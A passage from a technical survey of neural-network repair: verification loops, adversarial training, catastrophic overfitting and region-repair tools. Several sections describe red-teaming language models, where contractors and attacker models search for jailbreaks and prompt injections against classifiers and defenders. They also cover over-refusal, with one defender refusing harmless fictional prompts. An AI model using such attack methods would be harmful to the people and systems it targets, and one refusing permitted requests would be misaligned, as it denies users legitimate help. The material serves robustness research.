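| Every attempt at removal fails | No suitable weights exist, or the properties contradict each other | Check for overlapping boxes with different labels; loosen the property, lower the margin, change more layers |
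| The violation stays constant and its gradient is zero | A flat part of the network | Restart, or use a method without gradients |
| Counterexamples arrive quickly, then the search runs for hours | The verifier is trying to prove that none is left | A faster verifier, a larger margin, reuse of earlier proofs, or acceptance of the lower bound reached so far |
| Each removal step takes longer than the one before | The list of counterexamples is growing | Enforce part of the list first and add the constraints that fail |
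| The proof succeeds, but the network makes new mistakes | The weight change affected other inputs | A smaller initial penalty weight; a check of inputs that were right before |
| Counterexamples look like reasonable answers | The property is too strict | Allow several labels; have an expert review a sample |
| The same counterexample returns although the removal step reports success | The verifier and the training software round differently | A margin larger than the disagreement; one reference program for both |
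| The deployed network violates a property that the verifier proved | Rounding in the deployed arithmetic | Add a bound on the rounding error; verify the final, rounded weights |

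## Repair loops without a verifier: adversarial training

No exact verifier can handle a language model with 8 billion parameters, and a requirement such as "do not help with a crime" has no formula that could serve as g. A repair loop can still run if a falsifier replaces the verifier and a person or a second model judges whether an output is acceptable. Machine-learning researchers call this adversarial training and call the falsifier's search an attack.

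### The training objective and one update

For an image classifier, the usual requirement is local robustness around each training image. A loss function stands in for g. It is small when the network strongly favours the right class and large when it favours another. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) trains networks on the following problem, in which y is the correct label of the image x:

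```
minimise over θ:   the average, over all training pairs (x, y), of
                   the highest loss(θ, x′, y) for any x′ within r of x
```

One update of the weights has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and attack the network. For each image, look for the x′ with the highest loss, usually by projected gradient descent.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the attacked images with respect to the weights, and take one small step that lowers the loss.
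4. Discard the attacked images and draw the next batch.

The adversarial training objective resembles the robust optimisation problem behind repair, but it penalises violations instead of forbidding them. Suppose that correcting a violation near one image would lower the loss there by 2 and raise the worst loss near each of 99 other images by 0.03. The total loss would rise by 0.97, so minimising the average loss leaves the violation in place. Unlike SpecRepair's penalty method, adversarial training never increases the weight on a violation that persists.

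Step 4 also removes the list of counterexamples. The counting arguments based on Lipschitz constants depend on that list, so they don't limit how long adversarial training can keep finding violations. Training ends after a planned number of passes through the data, and a failed attack at that point doesn't prove that no violations remain.

Robust accuracy, the share of test images the network still classifies correctly under attack, is therefore only an upper bound on the share around which it is robust. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) lists results on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 8/255, or eight brightness steps per pixel. The best multi-step training in that list reached 50.49% under AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks. About half the test images therefore had a known violation nearby or were misclassified even without an attack.

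### When the search goes blind

Every step of an attack requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, so training against a ten-step attack takes several times as much computation as ordinary training. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) avoids most of the extra computation by taking a single step. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full radius in the direction that raises the loss.

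The single-step attack works if the loss is nearly linear around the image. Suppose instead that g is 1 at the original image, falls to −1, a violation, when a pixel has changed by four brightness steps, and is back at 1 after eight. The single-step attack follows the slope, jumps to eight and finds no violation. An attack that moves two brightness steps at a time reaches −1 on its second move. Training against the single-step attack can therefore succeed either by making the network robust or by curving the network's output so that the attack lands on a point with no violation.

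The second outcome often happens suddenly. *Fast is better than free* (2020) named it catastrophic overfitting and reported networks losing all their robustness to stronger attacks within a couple of passes through the data. Pan trained a network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and tested it after every pass with a ten-step attack. Accuracy under the ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single pass, while the network remained robust to FGSM.

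Pan then repeated the training and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two saved versions, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, but accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The similarity between the directions of the single-step and multi-step attacks dropped from 0.82 to 0, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Even a three-step attack was misleading, because accuracy under it rose to 86% as accuracy under the ten-step attack collapsed.

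Minimizing the training loss doesn't return the weights to a robust state. Pan measured the loss and robust accuracy along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level throughout, while robust accuracy fell by about 70%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a hidden trigger, because the attack's pattern comes to reveal the class. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with a one-step attack other than FGSM, which suggests that the weak search is the cause.

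### Remedies for catastrophic overfitting

The simplest remedy is to run a multi-step attack on a few images periodically and stop training when accuracy under that attack drops. *Fast is better than free* recovered some robustness this way in settings that otherwise ended at 0%. Adding random noise to the single-step attack takes no extra compute, but *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) notes that even a strong version of this method fails at larger radii. GradAlign, from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), adds a loss term that penalises differences in gradient direction within the neighbourhood of an image, which keeps the single step informative.

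Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best. It builds on a loss that also keeps the outputs for attacked and unattacked images close. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Single step, keeping the best version | 37.28% | 16.62% |
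| Single step with noise (N-FGSM) | 47.77% | 24.86% |
| Single step with GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% |
| Pan's loss with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% |
| Multi-step | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| Multi-step with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% |

Pan's method takes about half as long as multi-step training. The evidence for the resets is weaker than it looks in the table. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none of four collapsed with resets enabled, but a reset occurred in only one of those last four runs, and Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 53%. When the threshold was ten points instead of eight, the run that needed resets ended at 7.94%, because the average had also started to deteriorate by the time the threshold was reached.

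The monitor can also fail to detect a collapse. In one collapsed run, accuracy under the monitoring attack stayed high while robustness on the test set was lost. The monitor is itself a falsifier, so it can miss violations in the same way as the attack used for training.

### When old violations return

Discarding counterexamples can make a repair loop cycle forever. Suppose a network's two weights, u and v, both start at 0. One counterexample requires u ≥ 1 and another requires v ≥ 1. If each removal step makes the smallest change to the original weights that corrects only the latest counterexample, the loop moves to (1, 0), then to (0, 1), then back to (1, 0), and so on. If the loop keeps both counterexamples, it reaches (1, 1) in the second removal step. Adversarial training starts from the current weights instead of the original ones, but the loss on new data can still pull u back towards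 0 once no example keeps it at 1.

*MemLoss* (2025) shows this forgetting on a small two-dimensional problem. After the 116th pass through the data, the boundary between the two classes fitted the attacked points from that pass but no longer fitted those from the pass before.

Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, measured the effect on images. They trained networks against a multi-step attack, trained them further on either unaltered images or a single-step attack, and then tested them on the multi-step attack again. Right after the multi-step training, the networks correctly classified about 90% of attacked images on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10.

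| Second stage of training | Dataset | No remedy | Pseudo-replay | Both stages at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | MNIST | 3.72% | 95.93% | 95.44% |
| Single-step attack | MNIST | 2.56% | 96.25% | 94.29% |
| Unaltered images | CIFAR-10 | 15.19% | 41.21% | 44.86% |
| Single-step attack | CIFAR-10 | 17.14% | 43.00% | 42.56% |

The rows for the single-step attack may mix forgetting with catastrophic overfitting, which such an attack can cause by itself. The collapse in the rows for unaltered images is clearer evidence of forgetting, because those images can't cause catastrophic overfitting.

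Training on all the examples at once works well but requires the old ones. Zhou and Hua's pseudo-replay avoids this by distorting or blending the new images and training the network to give the same outputs on the altered images as it did before the second stage. The network loses some accuracy on the new task, scoring 52% instead of 60% under the single-step attack on CIFAR-10.

Other methods keep using old attacks. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (2018) found that networks forgot weak attacks when training moved on to stronger ones, so it mixed equal shares of attacks of every strength into each batch. *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (2024) stores a limited selection of old examples, from those the network handles easily to those it barely gets right.

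Training on old attacks is not enough if the search for new ones is incomplete. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this with KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. An earlier attacker had learned to beat KataGo by getting it to form a ring-shaped group of stones, whose danger it misjudged. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained against the latest attacker, and then a new attacker trained against KataGo. The training data still included games from all earlier rounds, and the final version of KataGo beat every attacker it had trained against.

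A newly trained attacker nevertheless won 81% of its games against this version, at a setting where KataGo plays at a superhuman level. Training the attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended program. It won with another variant of the ring, which human players find no harder than the original. After nine rounds of corrections, the program had learned to handle the variants found so far, but not rings in general.

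### People as the search: the Redwood Research study

The AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried adversarial training on a requirement that only people could judge. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used a language model to add one sentence to three-sentence story excerpts. A second model, the classifier, had to block every continuation in which a character was injured. A counterexample was a continuation with an injury that the classifier let through.

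The classifier started with 166,210 labelled examples. Three rounds of attack followed, each with a new kind of search:

1. Contractors wrote counterexamples by hand, which added 1,492 training examples.
2. The language model GPT-3 paraphrased these, and the team kept the paraphrases that still fooled the classifier. This added 12,514.
3. Contractors rewrote texts with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements. This added 4,904.

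After each round, the team trained a new classifier on all the examples collected so far. Before the three rounds, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a counterexample with the tool and 20 minutes without it. Afterwards, they needed 26 minutes with the tool and 44 without it. The 44-minute average is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 31 to 67 minutes.

The extra training did no visible harm. Each classifier blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, and human raters judged the stories that passed the filter about as good as unfiltered ones. However, performance on ordinary text didn't visibly improve. In a test with 2,447 injurious examples, the original and final classifiers each missed only two, so the test had little chance of detecting even a halving of the failure rate.

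The project aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injurious continuation. Ziegler, posting as dmz, concluded in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that it "fell well short of that target" and that the team's first announcement had been too positive. Random samples still included failures. After about 40 minutes with the tool, a colleague found a continuation in which a character plainly dies of a gruesome injury, and the classifier gave it a 0.1% probability of being injurious.

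One reason was that the classifier had barely learned the counterexamples. At a threshold of 50%, it judged more than 99% of held-out examples from the third round to be harmless, although people had labelled most of them injurious. The real filter's threshold of about 0.2% hid this problem, which the removal step of a constrained repair loop would have exposed.

Ziegler also suspects that the classifier learned to recognise the contractors' texts by telltale signs, and that the longer search times therefore overstate its general robustness. Contractors reused a few simple tactics and mostly found borderline cases. Ziegler would now reward them for finding blatant failures and retrain the classifier after each small batch, so that each tactic would stop working sooner.

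### Language models attacking language models

Newer loops replace the contractors with a second language model, the attacker. It learns by trial and error to write requests that draw harmful answers from the defender, and the defender trains on the requests that succeeded. This makes the search faster, but it also introduces a trivial solution. The defender can avoid harmful answers by refusing every request, just as a network can satisfy φ2 with constant outputs.

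To keep the defender from refusing harmless requests, *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) mixes such requests into every batch and rewards the defender for answering them helpfully. The attacker can also start refusing. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), one model plays both roles, and versions based on Llama 3.1 sometimes refused to write attacks, which weakens the search for violations.

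*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) ran three rounds of adversarial training on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. The attacker received no examples of known attacks. Its reward was the product of two scores, one for getting past the defender and one for keeping the original harmful intent, so it gained nothing by turning a harmful request into a harmless one. The defender first learned by trial and error to refuse the successful attacks. It then trained on its own best refusals and an equal number of helpful answers to harmless requests.

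The team tested the defender on five families of attacks it had not trained on. The table shows the average harm score, which is 0 for a refusal and approaches 1 for a specific and convincing harmful answer.

| Unseen attack | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording in response to refusals | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Tree search over rewordings | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
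| Genetic algorithm | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Persuasion techniques | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Translation into less common languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

The average fell by 43% after one round, 66% after two and 76% after three. A control experiment suggests that the variety of the attacks mattered. When the defender instead trained on attacks from the first family in the table, its harm score on that family fell by 72% to 87%, depending on the dataset, but its score on persuasion attacks hardly changed.

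After the first round, the defender refused none of 100 everyday instructions, but it answered only 44.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of 250 safe questions that resemble harmful ones. It answered 96% of the questions about the privacy of public figures and only 8% of those about harmless acts in games and fiction. Markasserithodi and colleagues point out that real attacks often use fictional framing, so the defender had learned to refuse prompts because of the framing itself. Its score on a general test of conversation quality fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. These measurements are from the first round, so the improvement in the next two may partly come from refusing more harmless requests.

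A model can also get a low harm score even if the correction is shallow. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) observes that a model that always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests. Such tests don't show whether the model would correct itself after its answer had started to go wrong.

OpenAI has run the largest published loop of this kind. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker with about as much computation as the company uses for the reinforcement learning of its main models. The attacker mostly practised prompt injection, placing instructions in material such as a web page or an email so that a model reading it follows them instead of its user. Defenders were rewarded for ignoring these instructions while still finishing the user's task, so they gained nothing by refusing to work.

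With only one defender, the attacker tended to settle on a narrow class of attacks. Training it against many defenders at once made it search for each one's weaknesses. In a smaller experiment, later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, which is evidence that the two sides were not cycling through the same strategies.

OpenAI then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, released in 2026. The team trained the model on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half, as well as on whole datasets and all programming tasks, which were held out of training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in these tests. It resisted every attack that people had written for a 2025 public competition, and fewer than 4% of the trained attacker's new attempts in that competition's setting succeeded.

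That last figure comes from testing GPT-5.6 against the same attacker that supplied its training data. KataGo also beat every attacker it had trained against, then lost to a new one. The closest equivalent test for GPT-5.6 would use an attacker trained from scratch against the finished model. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved", and they plan to train stronger attackers against each new model.

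## Repairing whole regions at once instead of point by point

A repair loop can prove the property for the whole input set only in its last search. Region repair instead replaces the constraint g(θ, x) ≥ 0 for every x in X with finitely many conditions that imply it. Any weights that meet these conditions satisfy the property on every input in the region, so no further search is needed. Some methods use conditions equivalent to the original constraint, while others use stricter ones and can therefore reject a network that satisfies the property.

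### Checking the corners of the linear pieces

A ReLU network divides its input set into pieces, one for each combination of active and inactive neurons that occurs in the set, and is linear on each piece. If the property consists of linear inequalities on the output that must all hold, it holds on a whole piece exactly when it holds at the piece's corners. The termination proofs for linear models use the same fact.

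Repair complicates matters because changing a weight can also move the pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a small network whose output, for inputs between 0 and 2, is

```
−max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)
```

Its two pieces meet at x = 1. The output falls from 0 to −1 on the left piece and stays at −1 on the right one. Changing the second neuron's weight on x from 1 to 2 turns it into max(0, 2x − 1). This makes the neuron steeper but also moves the boundary between the pieces from x = 1 to x = 0.5.

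Their decoupled network prevents this because the repair changes only one layer, in the copy of the weights that computes the values. The corners of the pieces therefore stay where they are, and the output at each corner is linear in the weight changes.

Suppose the output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The corners are 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If v is the change to the weight on x in the first neuron, the outputs at the corners become −0.5 − 0.5v, −1 − v and −1 − 1.5v. The upper limit at x = 0.5 requires v ≥ −0.2, and the lower limit at x = 1 requires v ≤ −0.2, so v must be −0.2. The outputs are then −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7. All three are within the limits, and so are the outputs at every input in between.

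The linear program has to check x = 1 once for each piece because a decoupled network's output can jump at a boundary. In another of Sotoudeh and Thakur's examples, the repair corrects only the points 0.5 and 1.5, and the output at x = 1 then jumps from −1.6 on the left to about −0.47 on the right. Correcting a single point therefore may not correct nearby points across a boundary.

The corner method gives stronger guarantees than retraining. It finds the smallest change to the chosen layer, and if the linear program has no solution, no change to that layer of the decoupled network can satisfy the property. Its running time is polynomial in the number of corners, but that number can be very large. For a network with m neurons and a region with n dimensions, theory suggests the number of pieces grows roughly as mⁿ. For an ACAS Xu network, which has 300 neurons, that is about 300 pieces along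 a line, 90,000 on a plane and 2.4 trillion across all five inputs.

Sotoudeh and Thakur could therefore compute the pieces quickly only along lines, or on planes for medium-sized networks. Repairing along a line can still be useful, as with one of their digit classifiers, which is 96.5% accurate on clean images but only 20% accurate on foggy ones. The line from a clean image to its foggy version contains that image with every strength of fog in between. A single repair can cover all of these images, but not images with a different pattern of fog.

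The later tool APRNN keeps the ordinary architecture. It requires each neuron to be in the same state at all corners of the region. This makes the network linear throughout the region, so APRNN only has to constrain the output at the corners. A box in which n inputs vary has 2ⁿ corners. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested APRNN on digit images in which up to 16 pixels could vary. With 16 pixels, the linear program had more than a billion coefficients, and solving it took over 10,000 seconds and 200 gigabytes of memory. Accuracy fell by up to 20%. On CIFAR-10, APRNN failed in all 20 attempts once ten input values could vary.

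### Repairing only the pieces that cause trouble

REASSURE avoids listing every piece. It starts from a known faulty input and adds two small networks for the piece that contains it, one to recognise the piece and one to correct the output there. The repair covers the whole piece, but violations on other pieces remain until someone finds and repairs them.

Ma and colleagues compare the result of a REASSURE repair to a lookup table. When they used 100 corrupted digit images for each repair, the network lost no accuracy on clean images but hardly improved on similar corrupted ones. The repairs took more than 4,000 seconds on average.

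*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* reports a less favourable result for REASSURE on ACAS Xu. After repairing 500 counterexamples per network, REASSURE corrected an average of 92.2% of 5,000 other counterexamples, but it also changed the advice on 85.1% of separate test inputs. This is surprising because the method confines each correction to one piece.

REGLO, which reduces steep slopes by changing the output layer, also works on individual linear pieces of the network. The gradient is constant on each piece and linear in the output layer's weights, so a limit on the slope is a convex constraint that covers every input in the piece. The repair can make other pieces steeper, so the network needs to be checked again. If these checks are repeated, the procedure resembles a repair loop that collects pieces instead of points.

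### Repairing with output bounds

Another approach computes a lower bound on g over the whole region and changes the weights until this bound is zero or more. It doesn't need to list any pieces or corners.

For example, suppose a neuron outputs max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1), both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the output must not exceed 2. Interval arithmetic uses the extreme values of the inputs to bound the expression 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. It is at most 2·1 − 3·0 + 1 = 3 and at least 2·0 − 3·1 + 1 = −2, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 3. The satisfaction function is 2 minus the output, so its lower bound is 2 − 3 = −1.

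With an offset of b instead of 1, the largest output is 2 + b (or 0 if that is negative). Lowering b to 0 therefore satisfies the property on the entire square, without any search for a counterexample. In a larger network, gradient descent can make such changes because the bound is a function of the weights.

The interval bound is exact here because each input occurs only once. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* gives an example with two hidden neurons in which it is not:

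```
output = 1 − 0.1·max(0, x₁ + 6x₂) − 0.1·max(0, x₁ − 6x₂)
```

The input x₁ stands for a protected attribute and ranges from 0 to 8, while x₂ ranges from −1 to 1. All the points in this box describe similar people. The network accepts a person if its output is zero or more. It accepts the person at (4, 0), so to be fair, it must accept everyone else in the box.

Interval arithmetic gives each neuron a maximum output of 14, so the lower bound on the network's output is 1 − 1.4 − 1.4 = −1.8. No input reaches this value, because one neuron reaches 14 only when x₂ = 1 and the other only when x₂ = −1. The true minimum is −0.6, at x₁ = 8.

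Raising the output offset from 1 to 1.6 therefore makes the network fair on the whole box. But the interval bound for the repaired network is still −1.2, so a method that relies on this bound would reject the repair. Such a method would have to raise the offset to 2.8, an increase three times as large as necessary.

Keeping the bounds as formulas in the inputs gives a tighter result. The straight line from the ReLU relaxation limits each neuron's output to at most 0.7·(z + 6), where z is the number it receives. Adding the two limits cancels x₂, so the network's output is at least 0.16 − 0.14x₁. The lowest value of this formula over the box is −0.96. Splitting the box tightens the bound further, by an amount that depends on which input is split.

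| How the bound is computed | Bound on the lowest output | Offset needed for a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −1.8 | 2.8 |
| Formulas in the inputs | −0.96 | 1.96 |
| Formulas, range of x₂ halved | −0.86 | 1.86 |
| Formulas, range of x₁ halved | −0.75 | 1.75 |
| Exact minimum | −0.6 | 1.6 |

### PatchPro and ProF

PatchPro, the tool from *Patch Synthesis*, leaves the original weights unchanged. It trains a separate small network, called a patch, for each region and adds the patch's output to the original scores for inputs in that region. For local robustness, the training loss uses an upper bound on how far each wrong class can outscore the right one anywhere in the region. Once the bounds rule this out for every wrong class, the repair is proved. If training doesn't achieve this, PatchPro halves the boxes with the worst bounds and continues.

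On three networks that classify digits, PatchPro repaired the regions around every set of 50 to 1,000 images. All 784 pixels could vary within a region, and the regions had a radius of up to 0.3. The repairs took between 13 seconds and 21 minutes. AutoAttack, a collection of attacks, then found no violation in any repaired region.

A single round of point repair did much worse. For the smallest network, with 50 images and a radius of 0.05, AutoAttack found violations near all 50 images after repair with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method or REASSURE, and near 49 of them after repair with APRNN.

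ART, an earlier tool that also trains against output bounds, worked much better on networks with few inputs. In the *Patch Synthesis* tests, it repaired all 35 of the five-input ACAS Xu networks and changed only 5.2% of their advice. On the digit classifiers, which have 784 inputs, it reduced accuracy by almost 90 percentage points, to about the level of guessing. Bounds can be much tighter with five inputs, especially since ART can split a five-dimensional region finely.

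PatchPro's task is easier than ART's because each patch acts only in a region whose correct label is already known. A patch that just adds a large enough constant to the correct class's score would also satisfy the property there. A successful patch therefore guarantees the property without showing that the original network can learn the correct behaviour.

PatchPro also uses its patches outside the repaired regions, choosing those trained for the class that the original network predicts. In the tests, it chose them using the prediction for the unaltered image and kept them for every attacked version. For two CIFAR-10 networks, this gave 93.4% and 88.3% accuracy under attack, the same as their ordinary accuracy. But a deployed system may receive only the attacked image. If the original network misclassifies that image, PatchPro adds patches for the wrong class. *Patch Synthesis* suggests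 first detecting attacked images with a separate method.

The CIFAR-10 networks were too large for PatchPro to compute useful bounds on the whole network, so it worked with the internal values just before the final layers. It estimated the range of these values from a sample of attacked images. Other images in the region may produce values outside this range, so these repairs have no formal guarantee.

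ProF, the tool from *Provable Fairness Repair*, changes the network itself. For each person on a repair list, it considers the whole set of similar people and proceeds in two steps:

1. Gradient descent changes every layer except the last, so that similar people produce similar internal values. The loss measures the width of the intervals that contain these values, and an ordinary training loss on a small sample protects accuracy.
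2. A mixed-integer program changes the last layer until the bounds prove that everyone in the set receives the same decision.

Interval bounds require excessive changes, so the second step uses formulas in the inputs instead. In these formulas, the unknown weights multiply quantities that vary over the region. ProF removes these products using duality, a standard result in linear programming. The program looks for multipliers that prove the lowest value over the region is acceptable, instead of imposing that requirement directly.

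The guarantee covers only the sets on the repair list. The evidence for other inputs comes from tests, where ProF reduced unfairness by an average of 95.9% on the full datasets and 93.2% across the input space, compared with 71.4% and 72.7% for the best earlier tool.

### ProRepair: correcting the features

Ma and colleagues divide a network into early layers, which turn the input into internal numbers called features, and the last few layers, which turn the features into scores. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method and APRNN usually repair the last layers, but this can change the scores for features that the network already handled well. In one backdoor repair, APRNN reduced accuracy by nearly 40%.

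Their tool, ProRepair, keeps the last layers and changes the early ones. It moves the features of a faulty input to a place where the last layers already give an allowed output. The set of all such features, called the preimage, is too complicated to compute, so ProRepair looks for one small box inside it:

1. Place a box, usually with a radius of 0.1, around the features of the counterexample.
2. Compute lower bounds on the satisfaction functions over this box, using only the last layers.
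3. If all the bounds are zero or more, stop. Otherwise, move the centre to the point in the box where the bounds that fail have the highest total, and return to step 2.

In the fairness example, the input (8, 0) has the features (8, 8) and an output of −0.6. Each move lowers both features by 0.1. After 31 moves the centre of the box is (4.9, 4.9), and every pair of features in the box, which extends 0.1 from the centre in each direction, gives an output of zero or more. ProRepair would then train the early layers to bring the features of (8, 0) close to this centre. If training aimed for the nearest point of the box instead, the gradient would shrink as the features approached that point, and they might stop just outside the box.

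To repair a region, ProRepair repeats four steps:

1. Compute a linear lower bound over the region and take the input where it is lowest as a candidate for the worst violation. Run the network on this input to check that it is a real counterexample.
2. Correct all the real counterexamples at once by moving their features.
3. Compute new bounds. If they prove the property on every region, stop.
4. Halve each unproved region and continue.

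ProRepair multiplies the width of each input's range by the absolute value of its coefficient in the bound, then splits the input with the largest product. In the fairness example, the bound is 0.16 − 0.14x₁, so the product is 8 × 0.14 = 1.12 for x₁ and zero for x₂. The table of bounds shows that splitting x₁ is the better choice. The candidate input is also correct, since the output reaches its true minimum at x₁ = 8.

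ProRepair is therefore a counterexample-guided loop as well as a region method. It computes new bounds for all regions after each change, so it can't miss a violation that returns, even though it doesn't keep old counterexamples as the basic loop does. The loop isn't guaranteed to end, and ProRepair gives up when the number of regions exceeds 10,000.

### What the 36 ACAS Xu repairs show

Ma and colleagues report that ProRepair repaired all 36 ACAS Xu networks in their safety test, compared with eight for APRNN. ProRepair took between 0.9 and 21 seconds per network and ended with 22 to 445 regions. For these networks, it also ran an exact verifier when the number of regions reached 100 and each time the number doubled after that. APRNN's successful repairs took 20 to 26 seconds, and the input set first had to be divided by hand into more than 500 boxes.

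This test compared ProRepair only with APRNN. Ma and colleagues call APRNN the best existing method, but they did not test SpecRepair or any other loop with exact search. In the 2023 experiments, Boetius and colleagues had already repaired all 34 networks in their collection with an early-exit verifier. PatchPro and ART had repaired 35. ProRepair may be faster than these tools, but its jump from eight repairs to 36 is only relative to APRNN.

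ProRepair also uses a different version of φ2, which requires "clear of conflict" to have the lowest score, whereas the original only forbids it from having the highest. This may explain why all 36 networks needed repair, although Katz and colleagues had found violations of the original in only 35. The stricter version also suits linear methods better, because they don't have to choose which of the four comparisons to satisfy.

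A network that always advises "clear of conflict" would also pass this test, so the results need a measure of how often the repaired networks still agree with the originals. Ma and colleagues don't report one for ACAS Xu, although they could have measured agreement on sampled inputs, as in the SpecRepair tests.

The experiments show that ProRepair's splitting rule helps. When ProRepair always split the input with the widest range, it repaired 34 of 36 networks, taking an average of 358 steps and 7.5 seconds. With its own rule, it repaired all 36, taking an average of 150 steps and 4.4 seconds.

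### How tighter bounds extend the reach

Ma and colleagues also tested how many input values in a CIFAR-10 image could vary, each by up to two brightness steps. They combined ProRepair with three ways of computing bounds and tried 50 repairs for each setting.

| Input values that vary | Interval arithmetic | CROWN-Forward | auto-LiRPA (tightest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 22 | 48 | 49 |
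| 120 | 6 | 45 | 48 |
| 160 | 0 | 34 | 41 |

With the tightest bounds, accuracy stayed near 76% at every size, and the average repair took about two seconds or less. APRNN handled at most nine varying inputs on this dataset, which is the basis for the claim that ProRepair handles 18 times as many dimensions.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so even 160 is a small fraction of them. In another test, Ma and colleagues let all 784 pixels of a digit image vary, and ProRepair succeeded in 49 of 50 cases. But the radius was only 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness step, so each region contained no ordinary 8-bit image except the original.

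Point-by-point loops have repaired much larger regions of this kind. SpecRepair's 100 successful single-image repairs on MNIST used a radius of 0.03, or more than seven brightness steps. These repairs started from a different network, already trained to be robust, so the figures can't be used to rank the two tools. They show that both exact search and point-by-point correction can work on high-dimensional regions.

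### Region repair and repair loops compared

The table compares the methods using evidence from their own tests and later comparisons. "Loop" means SpecRepair's removal step with an exact verifier.

| Method | What a success proves | Input dimension in tests | Architecture | Effect on accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | property on the whole region | 784, radius 0.03 | unchanged | usually small, sometimes severe | seconds to hours |
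| Sotoudeh and Thakur | property on the whole region, smallest change to one layer | lines and planes | two copies of the weights | varies widely | grows with the number of pieces |
| APRNN | property on the whole region | up to 16 | unchanged | losses of up to 20% on digits | hours at 16 dimensions |
| REASSURE | property on pieces with known faults | one piece at a time | added patches | none on digits | often over an hour |
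| PatchPro | property on every listed region | 784, radius 0.3 | added patches | none | seconds to minutes |
| ProRepair | property on the whole region | 784, radius 0.001; 160, two brightness steps | unchanged | losses of up to about 2% | seconds |

A completed proof gives the same guarantee whether it comes from corners, bounds or an exact search, but the meaning of a failure depends on the method. If the corner method fails, no suitable change to the chosen layer exists within the method's restrictions. If a method based on bounds fails, the network may be wrong or the bound may be too loose. An exact verifier settles the question if given enough time, but it may time out.

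Patches can be switched off outside the repaired region, which protects the network's behaviour there, but each new region adds parts to the network and may cause a jump in the output at the region's edge. Counterexample-guided loops and ProRepair return an ordinary network that other tools can check directly, but changing its weights can affect its output on any input.

Region repair is most useful when the region has few dimensions or the bounds are tight, because it avoids a long series of searches. A counterexample-guided loop works better when the bounds are loose, because it has to correct only actual violations. In the fairness example, the loop would raise the offset to 1.6, while region repair with interval bounds would have to raise it to 2.8.

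### Combining the two

ProRepair already combines the approaches in its ACAS Xu runs. It settles most regions with bounds that take little compute, uses counterexamples to guide the changes, and runs an exact verifier on the cases the bounds can't prove. ProRepair produces a single network, unlike nRepair, which also splits the input set but produces many.

A loop could also use bounds in its removal step. The step would have to prove that g is at least zero throughout a small box of radius ρ around each counterexample, instead of raising g to a margin at the counterexample alone. Any later counterexample would then lie more than ρ away from all earlier ones, so the earlier limit on the number of counterexamples would hold with ρ in place of τ/L.

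This version of the limit doesn't need a value of L that stays valid as the weights change. A narrow spike can't pass the test, because the bound covers the whole box around the counterexample. The limit still assumes that every removal step succeeds, and loose bounds make that harder as ρ grows. But the boxes can be much smaller than the full region, so their bounds should be tighter. An exact verifier would check the rest of the region.
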